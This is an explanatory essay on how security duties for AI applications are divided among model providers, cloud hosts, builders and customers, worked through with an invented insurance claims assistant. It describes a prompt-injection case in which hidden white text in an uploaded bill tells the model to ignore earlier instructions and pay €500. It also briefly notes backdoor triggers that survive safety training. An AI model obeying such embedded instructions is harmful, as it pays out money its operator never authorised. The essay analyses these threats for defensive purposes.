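# Shared responsibility models for securing AI applications

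## The parties to an AI application and the cloud origin of shared responsibility

A shared responsibility model is a published statement of which party performs which security duties for a service that several parties run or use. The idea comes from cloud computing, where one company owns the computers, another runs software on them, and each can easily assume that the other has handled some update or password rule. AI applications need such a statement because they usually involve even more companies. Different companies may train the model, host it, supply the software that connects it to data, build the product, and use it. If the product leaks a file or pays the wrong person, several of them may have contributed to the failure, and each can blame another. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, calls this an "accountability vacuum" and recommends a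 matrix that names an owner for each job, from looking after data to responding to incidents.

### The cloud original

The name comes from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Kamp, writing for the monitoring company Datadog, dates the first published version of the model to May 2011, when companies were moving existing software onto rented machines and were unsure who secured what. He credits a blog post by Jeff Barr, AWS's chief evangelist. In the post, *Updated AWS Security White Paper; New Risk and Compliance White Paper*, Barr mainly told readers that two company documents now described the model.

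The principle is a little older than its name. The Cloud Security Alliance (2009), an industry association that writes security guidance, observed that the lower in the stack a cloud provider's service stops, the more security work its customers must do themselves. It added that an organisation that hands over the work may still be accountable for the result.

Under AWS's current statement, *Shared responsibility*, the company is responsible for "security of the cloud", meaning the buildings, hardware, networking and software that run its services. The cloud customer is responsible for "security in the cloud", which covers whatever the customer installs, stores and configures there.

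How responsibility is split between the provider and the customer depends on what the customer rents. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), published by the US standards agency, gives the usual definitions. Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) provides processing, storage and networks on which the customer can run any software, including its own choice of operating system. Platform as a service (PaaS) provides a managed environment in which the customer installs an application and controls little beneath it. Software as a service (SaaS) provides a finished application, such as email in a web browser, in which the customer can change some settings at most.

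Who fixes a serious flaw in Linux depends on the type of cloud service. Under IaaS, a rented server is usually a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer that shares physical hardware with others like it. AWS patches the host operating system on the physical machine, and the customer patches the guest operating system inside the virtual one. If the customer doesn't, the guest stays vulnerable even if AWS has patched the host. Under PaaS, the cloud host (the party that runs the computers, storage and network) patches the operating system, and the customer is responsible for its own application code. Under SaaS, the cloud host also maintains the application, and the customer may never learn that the flaw existed.

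Responsibility for patching varies even among AWS's managed services. For some, such as the database service Amazon RDS, AWS develops and releases the patches, but the customer has to pick a maintenance window or schedule the restart. For others, such as the storage service Amazon S3, AWS applies patches without any action by the customer. A customer that uses both kinds has to know which services require it to act.

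NSA's *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024), a guidance sheet from the US National Security Agency, describes the wider division. Together with AWS's rules on patching, it gives roughly this picture:

| Duty | IaaS | PaaS | SaaS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing buildings and hardware | Host | Host | Host |
| Patching the operating system | Customer for the guest, host for what lies beneath | Host, sometimes at a time the customer sets | Host |
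| Securing application code | Customer | Customer | Host |
| Protecting data, accounts and access rules | Customer | Customer | Customer |

The top row is what AWS calls an inherited control, a specific safeguard that the customer must have in place but relies on another party to perform. The bottom row is always the customer's responsibility. Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud* lists data, endpoints (such as laptops and phones), accounts and access management as the customer's under every type of service. This is because cloud platforms, as the NSA puts it, "do what they're told", and no person on the host's side checks whether an instruction was wise. If a customer opens a private folder to the whole internet, the platform treats that as a valid instruction.

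Cloud hosts publish the division of responsibility, but customers do not always follow it. *Understanding the Shared Responsibilities Model in Cloud Services* (Sisodia and Khan, 2022) cites a 2020 survey by Oracle and KPMG in which only 18 percent of respondents said they completely understood their responsibilities for every type of service. In 2024 the NSA was still warning that customers often expect the host to protect more than it does. Google Cloud attributes most cloud breaches to misconfiguration. This explanation favors cloud hosts, since configuration is mostly the customer's job. But Google also concedes that the model "stops short" of helping customers achieve better security. It offers what it calls "shared fate", in which the host supplies secure default settings and ready-made templates and helps to arrange cyber-insurance.

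The categories are also dated, because cloud hosts now sell many services that fall between them, such as "serverless" functions, which run a customer's code on demand with no server for the customer to manage. The Cloud Security Alliance has said that the newer designs fit poorly into the 2011 scheme.

AI applications add parties as well as services. *Security Challenges for Cloud or Fog computing-Based AI Applications* (Pakmehr, Aßmuth and colleagues, 2023) argues that duties need to be defined most clearly at the interfaces between parties, because a weakness in one party's layer can reach the layers above it. Adding parties can quickly increase the number of interfaces, from one between two parties to as many as ten among five.

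### Five parties and one insurance claim

Later sections also use the following invented example. A software firm builds a claims assistant and sells it to a household goods insurer. The firm calls another company's model through a cloud host rather than training its own, and it uses a third party's software to connect the model to the rest of the system. The assistant can look up policy documents and pay claims of up to €500 without an employee's approval.

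The company that trained the model is the model provider, and the company whose machines run it is the cloud host. The maker of the connecting software is the orchestration provider. The software firm is the application builder, and the insurer is the customer. One company can fill more than one role: Google, for instance, both trains models and runs a cloud. (The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, a catalog of safeguards, defines similar roles formally.)

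From here on, "customer" means the insurer, the organisation that uses the finished service and whose data and staff are exposed to it. In a cloud host's documents, the word means whoever rents from the host, which in this example is the software firm.

Real insurers are close to this. Fully automated processing accounted for 49.7 percent of claims in Allianz's German pet insurance business in 2025, according to the company's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. In Australia, Allianz uses several AI agents to process claims for spoiled food worth less than 500 Australian dollars. A person still makes the final payment decision, according to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, whereas the invented assistant pays claims itself.

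Suppose a policyholder's washing machine floods her kitchen. She types a description into the insurer's website and uploads a plumber's bill for €340. The application builder's program receives her message and passes it to the orchestration software, which searches the insurer's policy documents for passages on water damage and copies them. This is retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means fetching documents when a user asks a question and placing them in the model's input.

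The orchestration software then assembles one long text. It begins with the system prompt, the application builder's standing instructions, which might tell the model to apply the policy and to request no payment above €500. The policyholder's message follows, then the text of the bill, the retrieved passages and a list of available tools. A tool is an outside function that a model can call. The assistant has two tools, a search of the claims database and a payment system.

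The assembled text goes to the cloud host, whose machines run the model. The model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called model weights, that determine how it turns input into output. The model provider produced these weights by training. The application builder may earlier have arranged fine-tuning, which is further training on extra data such as old claims letters. Fine-tuning changes the weights, whereas retrieval changes only the model's input.

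The model first outputs a request to search the claims database. The orchestration software runs the search, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model. A model set up to carry out a task in several steps by calling tools is an agent. After another round or two, the model outputs a request to pay €340. Before the payment is made, a guardrail written as a line of ordinary code compares the amount with the €500 limit. A guardrail is a filter or rule outside the model that checks its inputs, outputs or actions. Because €340 is under the limit, the payment goes out and the policyholder gets a message.

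The insurer therefore bought much more than a model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "AI model" for the engine and "AI system" for the whole assembly, including its interface and filters. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 studies of the security of hosted models and divides such a system into five layers, from the supply of the model up to the use of its output. The paper's list of parties includes the outsiders whose web pages, files and tool responses end up in the model's input, which in the example means the plumber. No vendor's division of duties can bind these outsiders.

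### What a language model changes

Suppose the plumber's bill contains a line, in white type on a white background, that says to ignore earlier instructions and approve €500. The policyholder never sees it, but the orchestration software extracts it with the rest of the text, and the model may act on it. This is prompt injection, text from a user or a document that makes a model follow instructions its operator did not intend. The guardrail would let the payment through because €500 is within the limit.

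Security engineers have faced the underlying problem before. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same channel as voices, so a caller could send commands by whistling. A redesign that was standard by the 1980s solved this by moving the commands to a separate channel (Schneier, 2024, *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*). Databases had a version of the problem called SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into web forms. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which specify in advance which part of a query is a command, so the database never treats the rest as one.

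Language models have no equivalent of parameterised queries. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a model only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Zhou and colleagues similarly argue that the system prompt, the user's message and third-party content should carry different levels of authority, but that current models have no point at which to enforce the difference. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

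This matters a great deal for dividing duties. When the telephone company rebuilt its switches, the repair protected every caller, but no party has a complete repair for prompt injection. Each can only make an attack less likely to succeed or limit the damage. The model provider can train the model to prioritize the system prompt. The orchestration provider can mark outside text as data, and the application builder can restrict payments in ordinary code. The insurer can decide that the assistant should not make payments. David C puts most weight on safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do. That seems right given how the model works, but it leaves open who should build those safeguards. Microsoft makes its customers responsible for mitigating prompt injection, which here would mean the software firm.

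A language model's behaviour is also probabilistic. Ordinary software usually does the same thing each time it receives the same input. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the program running it commonly picks among them partly at random, so the doctored bill might fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. Test results are therefore rates. In InjecAgent, a benchmark that Zhou and colleagues cite, planted instructions succeeded in 24 percent of tests against an agent built on GPT-4, although that model dates from 2023 and the figure is weak evidence about current ones. An auditor can check whether a server has a patch, but somebody must choose an acceptable failure rate before the auditor can check whether an assistant "resists prompt injection". A duty that omits this rate is hard to enforce.

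An AI model is harder to inspect than the cloud infrastructure it runs on. The NSA notes that cloud customers usually cannot test the host's infrastructure and suggests that they consider independent assessments instead, but the host can examine its own machines. A host that holds a model's weights can copy them and check that nobody has altered them, but it cannot tell from the weights how the model will respond to every possible text. In one study that Zhou and colleagues review, researchers deliberately trained hidden triggers into models, and standard safety training failed to remove them.

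The application builder and the insurer typically see less than the host does. They send text, receive text and pay for the tokens, but they cannot directly see which model produced the answer. Zhou and colleagues describe a mid-2024 audit of nine companies hosting four of Meta's Llama models, whose weights Meta had released. Of the 31 services tested, 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's own weights. A compressed copy of the model or a cheaper substitute could cause such a difference. The auditors could detect it only because they had the original weights for comparison. With a closed model, an outside customer can compare the service's answers only with its own earlier ones. This may reveal a change, but it cannot establish which model the service originally used.

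## What it means to be responsible for a security duty

Suppose the claims assistant acts on the plumber's doctored bill and pays €500 instead of €340. After such a failure, according to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Who's responsible when AI goes wrong?*, the model provider tends to blame the configuration, the cloud host its tenant, and the application team the model's limits. All three may be telling the truth, because "responsible" has several meanings and each can pick the one that suits it.

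### Four senses of "responsible"

A company can be responsible for a duty because it does the work, must answer for the result, is legally liable for the harm, or is able to prevent the harm. Each of these may apply to a different company. The software firm wrote the €500 limit, but the insurer has to explain the loss to its auditors, and a court might make either of them pay. The orchestration provider, whose software extracts the text from bills, may have been best able to discard white text on a white background, even if nobody asked it to.

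*Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) adapts a scheme by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart to distinguish four senses of responsibility: causal responsibility (being a cause of the event, though not necessarily the main one), role-responsibility (having tasks or duties that come with a role), legal liability and moral responsibility. Doing the work of a security duty falls under role-responsibility. Answering for the result is close to what the paper calls moral accountability, except that security documents usually name the accountable party before anyone has done anything wrong.

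They treat the ability to prevent harm as a condition of moral responsibility, not as one of their four senses of responsibility. A party is morally responsible for a harm only if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm and could practically have chosen not to cause it. They also hold that a role should be clearly stated, suit its context, be achievable with the support available and not conflict with the party's other duties.

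Porter and colleagues treat causing a harm as necessary but not sufficient for legal liability. The model helped cause the €500 payment, but the model provider is not liable for negligence unless it also breached a legal duty. Vicarious liability, under which an employer is liable for an employee's wrong, complicates the causation requirement. Ryan and colleagues (2024) note in *What's my role?* that a party can be vicariously responsible without having contributed to the harm.

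The requirement that a role be achievable matters most for the people at the end of the chain. Suppose the insurer makes one clerk approve every payment, and 1,000 arrive in an eight-hour day. The clerk does the work and will answer for mistakes, but has under 29 seconds per bill and no practical way to find hidden text. Porter and colleagues use the term "liability sink" for a person who absorbs a whole system's liability like this. They cite the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent, but the company's engineering failures were also well documented, and she alone carried criminal liability.

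Guidance for companies often mixes the senses of "responsible". ShanShan Pa, in an article for ISACA, an association of IT auditors, compares the model provider to a car manufacturer, the platform to a dealership and the end user to a driver. The article opens with the question of who is accountable, then mostly lists tasks, and ends with a driver who is responsible for an accident they caused. Unlike a driver, who can see the road, the insurer can't see the white text. The Coalition for Secure AI avoids some of this confusion by naming a single accountable party for each duty.

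### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. The site's chatbot said that travellers could claim the reduced bereavement fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page that said the airline did not accept claims after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, flew at full fare and applied for a refund, which the airline refused.

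In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (February 2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. He ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. Negligent misrepresentation requires a duty of care, a misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss.

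Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took the airline to be claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. He called this "a remarkable submission" and replied that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. His reply fits the scheme of Porter and colleagues, in which software can have tasks but no legal or moral duties, and a company that claims to have passed its responsibility to a machine is evading it.

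Air Canada was liable and also had to answer for the chatbot, but it could not explain why customers should trust one of its pages over another. The decision does not record who did the work of building or maintaining the chatbot, and the airline gave the tribunal no information about the chatbot's nature. Rivers did not need to know who did the work, because he found that the airline itself had failed to take reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate.

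Responsibility in the sense of prevention is more interesting here, because Moffatt could also have prevented the loss by clicking on the link. For this one booking, that might even have been the easiest precaution. Rivers held that customers need not check one part of a website against another. I think the effort involved also supports his view, because the airline can correct the chatbot once, whereas every customer would have to check every answer.

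Rivers did not decide whether a chatbot's maker could be liable to the customer, or whether an airline could recover its loss from the maker, because no supplier was a party to the case. Recovery by the airline would depend largely on its contract with the maker. Rivers found a lack of reasonable care, but he did not say how much testing would have been enough or hold that a company must pay for every wrong answer. He also left open whether contract terms could have protected the airline, because it never produced the terms it relied on.

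The decision carries limited legal weight. Business Law Today points out that it did not come from a court, and the legal academic Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it low-level and "rather superficially analyzed". The technology lawyer Barry Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The decision suggests that a policyholder misled by the claims assistant could take legal action against the insurer, whoever built the assistant. What the software firm would then owe the insurer is a separate dispute.

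### What "shared" can mean

Tables that divide security duties often have cells marked "shared". David Skrdla, an auditor on the panel recorded in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementing the Shared Security Responsibility Model in the Cloud* (2024), called this area "often the most interesting, and sometimes the most ambiguous". "Shared" can refer to at least four arrangements.

A party can inherit a security control from another, as when a cloud customer relies on the provider to secure the buildings. In NIST's glossary definition of *control inheritance*, parties other than the one relying on the control also assess and monitor it, so the relying party may have no evidence of its own that the control works. A duty can also be split, as when the provider patches the host operating system and the customer patches the guest. NIST uses a similar term, *hybrid control*, for a control that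 is partly common to many systems and partly specific to one.

When a duty is duplicated, two parties each perform all of it, and either can catch what the other misses. When it is joint, neither party can produce the result alone. For example, patching an Amazon database is a joint duty when the patch waits for the customer to schedule a restart.

Suppose a table lists screening bills for hidden instructions as a duty shared by the application builder and the insurer. That entry could mean any of the following. The last column below assumes that each party does its part with probability 0.95, independently of the other.

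| Kind of sharing | What the parties do | When screening fails | Chance that screening covers every bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited | The builder screens every bill and the insurer relies on it | The builder fails | 95% |
| Split into parts | The builder screens uploaded bills and the insurer screens emailed ones | Either fails, for its own bills | About 90% |
| Duplicated | Both screen every bill | Both fail | 99.75% |
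| Joint | The builder's software flags suspicious bills and the insurer's staff stop the payments | Either fails | About 90% |

If the builder thinks the duty is split and the insurer thinks it is inherited, nobody screens the emailed bills, even though both companies have complied with the cell as they read it.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementing CCM* (2025) describes two kinds of shared control in the Cloud Controls Matrix, a control catalog for cloud services. The parties carry out "shared dependent" controls together, while each must carry out "shared independent" controls separately. This distinction shows whether the parties have to cooperate, but not whether one party's success makes up for the other's failure. An inventory of suppliers, for example, is shared independent, but the builder's list does not help complete the insurer's. AWS likewise counts staff training as a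 shared control, although it trains only its own employees.

The Alliance's newer catalog for AI has a similar case. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) gives model, orchestration and application providers the same instruction, to arrange independent assessments at least once a year. Each assessment covers only the provider's own part of the system, so all three could pass without anyone examining how the parts work together.

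### Chains and backups

Chains of duties are less reliable than they look. If a system needs five duties, and each party independently performs its duty with probability 0.95, the chance that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. At any given time, there is almost a one-in-four chance that at least one duty is not being performed, even though every party could report a 95 percent success rate.

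Backups seem to do the opposite. If two independent filters each miss 5 percent of attacks, together they miss only 0.25 percent (0.05 × 0.05).

Both calculations assume that failures are independent. If failures tend to coincide, the chain is more reliable than calculated and the pair of filters is less reliable. The chain then holds more than 77 percent of the time, and up to 95 percent if all five duties always fail together. For the filters, suppose one attack in ten is hard to detect, and each filter misses half of the hard attacks and none of the others. Each still misses 5 percent of all attacks. Even if the filters fail independently on the hard attacks, a quarter of them get past both, which is 2.5 percent of all attacks and ten times the earlier figure. If the two filters run on the same model and miss exactly the same attacks, the second adds nothing and the rate is 5 percent.

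*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the general point that two models which both succeed on easy items and fail on hard ones will agree more often than independence predicts, even if neither influences the other. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson found the same problem in programs written by people. They tested 27 programs written separately at two universities to one specification. The programs were individually very reliable, but several failed on the same input substantially more often than would be expected if they failed independently. Shape of Code's *reliability via n version programming* (2026) reports renewed interest in running many versions of a program, now that language models write code cheaply.

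Buying the two filters from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even across companies and designs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions.

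Neither study tested security filters, so these numbers can't simply go into the formula. But given these results, anyone who multiplies two miss rates together needs to show that the filters' misses are independent. An attacker makes joint misses more likely by searching for inputs that both filters miss instead of sending random ones.

People can also undo the benefit of a backup by relying on it. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows that a system with more redundancy can be less reliable, because each person leaves the work to the other. If the builder and the insurer each screen only 75 percent of bills because the other is also screening, together they cover about 94 percent, slightly less than one party screening 95 percent alone.

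### Giving the duty to the cheapest preventer

The arithmetic shows what a division of duties achieves, but not who should have which duty. Economists and lawyers have a standard answer, which they call the doctrine of the least-cost avoider. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security*, put it as a long-known principle that liability should go to the party that can best manage the risk. The argument runs as follows:

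1. Several parties could reduce the risk of some harm, at different costs.
2. The best arrangement has the lowest total of prevention costs and expected losses, whoever pays them.
3. That total is lowest when the party with the cheapest effective precaution takes it.
4. A company takes a precaution only if doing so lowers its own expected costs.
5. The cheapest preventer should therefore have the duty, and should bear enough of the loss to make performing it worthwhile.

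Suppose a security failure in the claims assistant would cost €1,000,000 and has a 5 percent chance of happening this year, so the expected loss is €50,000. The builder can cut the risk to 1 percent for €10,000, and the insurer, as the customer, can cut it to 3 percent for €15,000.

| Who acts | Cost of prevention | Remaining expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | €0 | €50,000 | €50,000 |
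| Customer | €15,000 | €30,000 | €45,000 |
| Builder | €10,000 | €10,000 | €20,000 |

The builder should act alone. If the customer also acted, prevention by itself would cost €25,000, more than the lowest total in the table.

But if the customer bears the whole loss, the builder saves nothing by spending €10,000 on its precaution, so it may well not take it. The customer then takes its own, worse precaution, because spending €15,000 reduces its expected loss by €20,000. Together, the two companies end up €25,000 worse off than they need to be.

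If the builder bore the loss instead, it would spend €10,000 to save €40,000. Bearing any share above a quarter would be enough, since a quarter of €40,000 equals the cost of the precaution. The customer could also pay the builder to take the precaution. Any price between €10,000 and €35,000 would leave both better off, provided the customer can tell that the builder has done the work.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* gives the general form. Let *P* be the probability that the system works, which rises with the parties' efforts, with diminishing returns. Party *i* gains *v*ᵢ if the system works, and each unit of effort costs it *c*ᵢ. If *P* depends on the sum of the efforts, a party left to itself works until *v*ᵢ*P*′ = *c*ᵢ, where *P*′ is the increase in *P* from one more unit of effort. For two parties together, the best total effort satisfies (*v*₁ + *v*₂)*P*′ = *c*, where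 *c* is the lower of their two costs. Total effort is always too low because each party ignores the other's gain. The party with the higher ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, and the other free-rides.

Varian notes that this can be the "wrong" party, as in the example, where the customer acts only because it has more to lose. His remedy is to make the party with the lower cost pay for the other's loss whenever the system fails.

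The best-known evidence comes from disputed cash machine withdrawals. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, reports that American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks spent less on security and had much less fraud. Other differences between the four countries could have contributed, but the result is hard to explain by technology or budgets alone.

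### Objections to the argument

The example assumes that everyone knows the costs and the risks. Anderson and Moore observe that, in practice, buyers cannot judge how secure software is, and often the vendor can't either. Buyers therefore won't pay extra for security, and vendors have little reason to provide it. *P* is especially hard to estimate for an AI agent. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that a developer cannot predict which false output a model will produce from a new input, and a user cannot predict which series of tool calls an agent will choose.

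This is a serious difficulty, but applying the rule only requires ranking the parties. In the example, the builder's precaution would remain a better choice than the customer's until its cost reached €35,000, three and a half times the estimate. Liability also gives a company a reason to find out its own risks. *Acting with AI* proposes using the log of the interaction as the main evidence when cases are decided afterwards, which would help only if someone had kept a log.

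Assigning responsibility is harder when a harm has several causes and no single party can prevent it. Varian acknowledges that the least-cost rule is correct only in special circumstances, such as when reliability depends on the parties' combined effort. In his "weakest-link" case, reliability depends on whoever makes the least effort. Suppose the assistant is safe only if the builder restricts its payments and the insurer protects its staff accounts. If the builder must compensate the insurer in full for every failure, the insurer has no financial reason to protect the accounts, and the builder's work is wasted.

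Varian's solution is a negligence rule. A court sets a standard of due care for each party, and a party that falls short pays the other's losses if the system fails. If one party meets its standard, the other's best choice is to meet its own. The rule addresses the incentives, but someone must still set the standard, which is hard for a safeguard that works only some of the time.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly warns that where several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that bears none of the loss will underinvest in reducing it. It adds that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately allocated liability across all the layers of such a system. One partial attempt is a 2026 Colorado law which, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), divides liability between developers and deployers by their relative fault, but only in certain discrimination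 cases involving automated decisions.

Finally, the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply may not have enough money to pay for the damage. If the builder's total assets are €200,000, it can't lose more than that, however large the judgment against it. Cutting the risk from 5 to 1 percent then saves it only €8,000, which is less than the precaution costs, so even full liability won't give it a financial reason to act.

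Compulsory insurance could help, since an insurer whose own money is at stake might demand the precaution. But Anderson and Moore point out that insurers dislike risks that hit many clients at once, and they doubted that even Microsoft could buy cover if the law made vendors bear all software risks. The same worry applies here, because an attack that works on one widely used model could hit many assistants together. If the builder is small, it may be better to give it the duty but leave the loss with the customer. The customer would then make the €10,000 precaution a condition of the purchase and check that the builder has taken it before the assistant handles any claims.

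## How Microsoft, Amazon and Google divide the duties

Microsoft, Amazon and Google each publish guidance on who secures what when a company runs AI on their clouds. Microsoft divides an AI application into layers and assigns the security work in each. Amazon sorts projects by how much of the model and data the company owns. Google lists risks and links each one to the party that makes the model, the party that builds on it, or both. All three write for the company that rents their cloud services, here the software firm, and hardly mention the insurer.

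### Microsoft's three layers

Microsoft divides an AI application into a platform layer, an application layer and a usage layer. As a rule, whoever performs a task also secures it, although an AI provider may leave some settings to the company renting the service.

The AI platform is the model and the infrastructure that runs it. Its operator must protect the machines, the training data and the model weights. The platform also needs a safety system that filters harmful instructions from inputs and harmful content from outputs. Microsoft builds such systems into its Azure OpenAI Service, which hosts models for other companies' applications, and into finished products such as Security Copilot.

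The AI application is the software around the model. A simple one passes the user's words to the model and returns the answer, while a more complex one adds documents and uses plugins to reach other systems. This layer needs its own safety system to inspect the text assembled for the model (Microsoft calls it the "metaprompt") and the exchanges with plugins and data sources. In the claims assistant, the €500 limit and any check of the plumber's bill belong in this layer.

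AI usage covers what people do with the application. Most of the protection is ordinary: managing accounts and devices, governing data and monitoring activity. But Microsoft emphasises users' behaviour more than usual, because what a user types influences the output so much. It wants companies to update their acceptable-use policies and teach staff about attacks that use convincing fake text, voices and videos.

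How the duties fall depends on what the company rents. Microsoft publishes the division as a diagram. Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* describes the PaaS and SaaS cases in words, and an e-book from Microsoft adds the IaaS case, in which a company brings its own model. Together they give roughly this picture:

| Duty | IaaS (own model) | PaaS (such as Azure OpenAI) | SaaS (such as Copilot) |
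|---|---|---|---|
| Usage: training staff, setting policies, managing accounts and data | Cloud customer | Cloud customer | Cloud customer |
| Application: designing it, configuring plugins, building its safety system | Cloud customer | Cloud customer | Microsoft |
| Platform: designing, tuning and integrating the model | Cloud customer | Shared | Microsoft |
| Platform: running the machines underneath | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |

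The written version lists model design, tuning and integration as shared under PaaS. But later on the same page, Microsoft says that its PaaS customers "own" the design and implementation of models and applications, including fine-tuning and integration. Both statements can be true if Microsoft runs the tuning service while the builder chooses the model and the training examples. In that case the duty is split, and the diagram would be more useful if it named the two parts. If the software firm fine-tunes the model on old claims letters, for example, the tuned model might be more likely to follow instructions hidden in a bill. The label "shared" leaves unclear whether Microsoft or the software firm should have tested for that.

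Microsoft advises companies to start with finished products such as Copilot and to move to PaaS only if those don't meet a need. It says only organisations with deep expertise in data science, security, privacy and ethics should build their own models. Its reason is that finished products leave a company with the least to design, operate and secure, which follows from the table. A firm without security staff would probably do well to take this advice, even though Microsoft sells the products it recommends.

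The company is responsible for the first row of the table whatever it buys. Copilot, for instance, can read only what its user is already allowed to read, so a clerk cannot use it to see the payroll unless someone has mistakenly opened the payroll folder to all staff. In that case, Copilot could read the file and might find it much faster than the clerk would have.

### Amazon's five scopes

With AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix*, a company first assigns its project a "scope", a number from 1 to 5 that rises with the company's ownership of the model and the associated data. A companion AWS post, *Securing generative AI*, explains which parts of the system the company controls in each scope.

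| Scope | What the company does | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Consumer application | Lets staff use a public chatbot on the provider's ordinary terms | Its own data |
| 2. Enterprise application | Buys an application with AI features under a business contract | Its own data |
| 3. Pre-trained model | Builds an application that calls another company's model | Its data and the application |
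| 4. Fine-tuned model | Trains another company's model further on its own examples | All of the above, the fine-tuning data and the tuned model |
| 5. Self-trained model | Trains a model from scratch | Everything |

Scopes 1 and 2 differ in the contract but are technically the same, since data takes the same path and the company controls the same part of it. A Scope 2 buyer can ask whether the provider will train on its data, pass the data to other model providers, or defend the buyer against claims that the output infringes a copyright. But AWS concedes that the buyer cannot directly add controls for these risks inside the application. It can only study the provider's controls, review design documents and ask for reports from independent auditors.

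The company then works through AWS's five disciplines: governance and compliance, legal and privacy, risk management, controls, and resilience. The requirements of each discipline depend on the scope. Under governance, a company in Scope 1 should prefer public data, because the chatbot's provider may use whatever staff type to improve its service. In Scopes 4 and 5, the company should treat the model as being as sensitive as the most sensitive data used to train it, and restrict access accordingly.

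The distinction between Scopes 3 and 4 matters in the legal discipline. Suppose the software firm has fine-tuned the model on old claims letters, and a policyholder uses her right under European law to have her data erased. Deleting her letter from the firm's files would not change the model's weights, so the firm would also have to remove it from the training set and repeat the fine-tuning, which can be expensive. If the assistant instead retrieved letters when needed, the firm would only have to delete hers. AWS therefore advises companies to keep personal data out of training and supply it through retrieval.

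Risk management in Scopes 1 and 2 mostly means evaluating the provider. From Scope 3 upwards, the company must also work out how someone could attack its own application, including by prompt injection. The controls discipline covers safeguards such as limits on who may call the model. Resilience, which is easy to forget, means keeping the service running. For example, an insurer whose only claims channel is the assistant needs to know what happens when the model is unavailable.

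All this gives a company a good list of considerations, but the matrix does not assign each control to a party. In May 2026, the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* stated that AWS had no published shared responsibility model for AI, although Amazon contributes to the coalition. That is fair if such a model means a list of AI duties with a responsible party beside each. The companion post comes close because it marks who controls the model, the application and the data in each scope, but controlling part of a system is not the same as having a specific duty to secure it.

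Amazon's other documents don't supply the missing list. AWS's *Security, Guardrails, and Observability in Amazon Bedrock*, part of the documentation for its model-hosting service, repeats the general division between security "of" and "in" the cloud. *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock* applies that division to one duty. AWS responds to incidents in the Bedrock service itself, and the cloud customer responds to incidents on its own side. A security guide AWS (2026) published in February relies on the scoping matrix and a separate matrix for agents.

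A newer "AI Security Framework" from AWS sorts controls by what the AI does (answers, connects to data or acts), where the control operates, and the project's stage. In its example, a hidden instruction asks for every credit card number, and ten successive steps could each stop the attack or limit the damage. The post names AWS products for each step but doesn't specify who must configure them, though most would presumably need some work by the builder.

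The example suits the ten steps because the attacker wants data that the agent has no permission to read, and the permission check alone would stop the request. The plumber's bill, however, contains a request that the claims assistant is allowed to carry out. The policyholder has logged in under her own name, the payment system accepts requests from the assistant, and €500 is within the limit. Most of the ten steps would therefore let the payment through. The main one that could stop it is the filter on the model's input, and only if the builder sends the text of uploaded bills through it.

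### Google's risk map

Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) comes closest of the three to naming a party for each control. *SAIF Map* divides an AI system into data, infrastructure, model and application, and shows where risks arise in each. Google's *Risks* links each risk to the "model creator", the "model consumer" or both, depending on who is responsible for the controls that reduce it. A model creator trains or develops models, for itself or for others, while a model consumer uses models to build products and applications.

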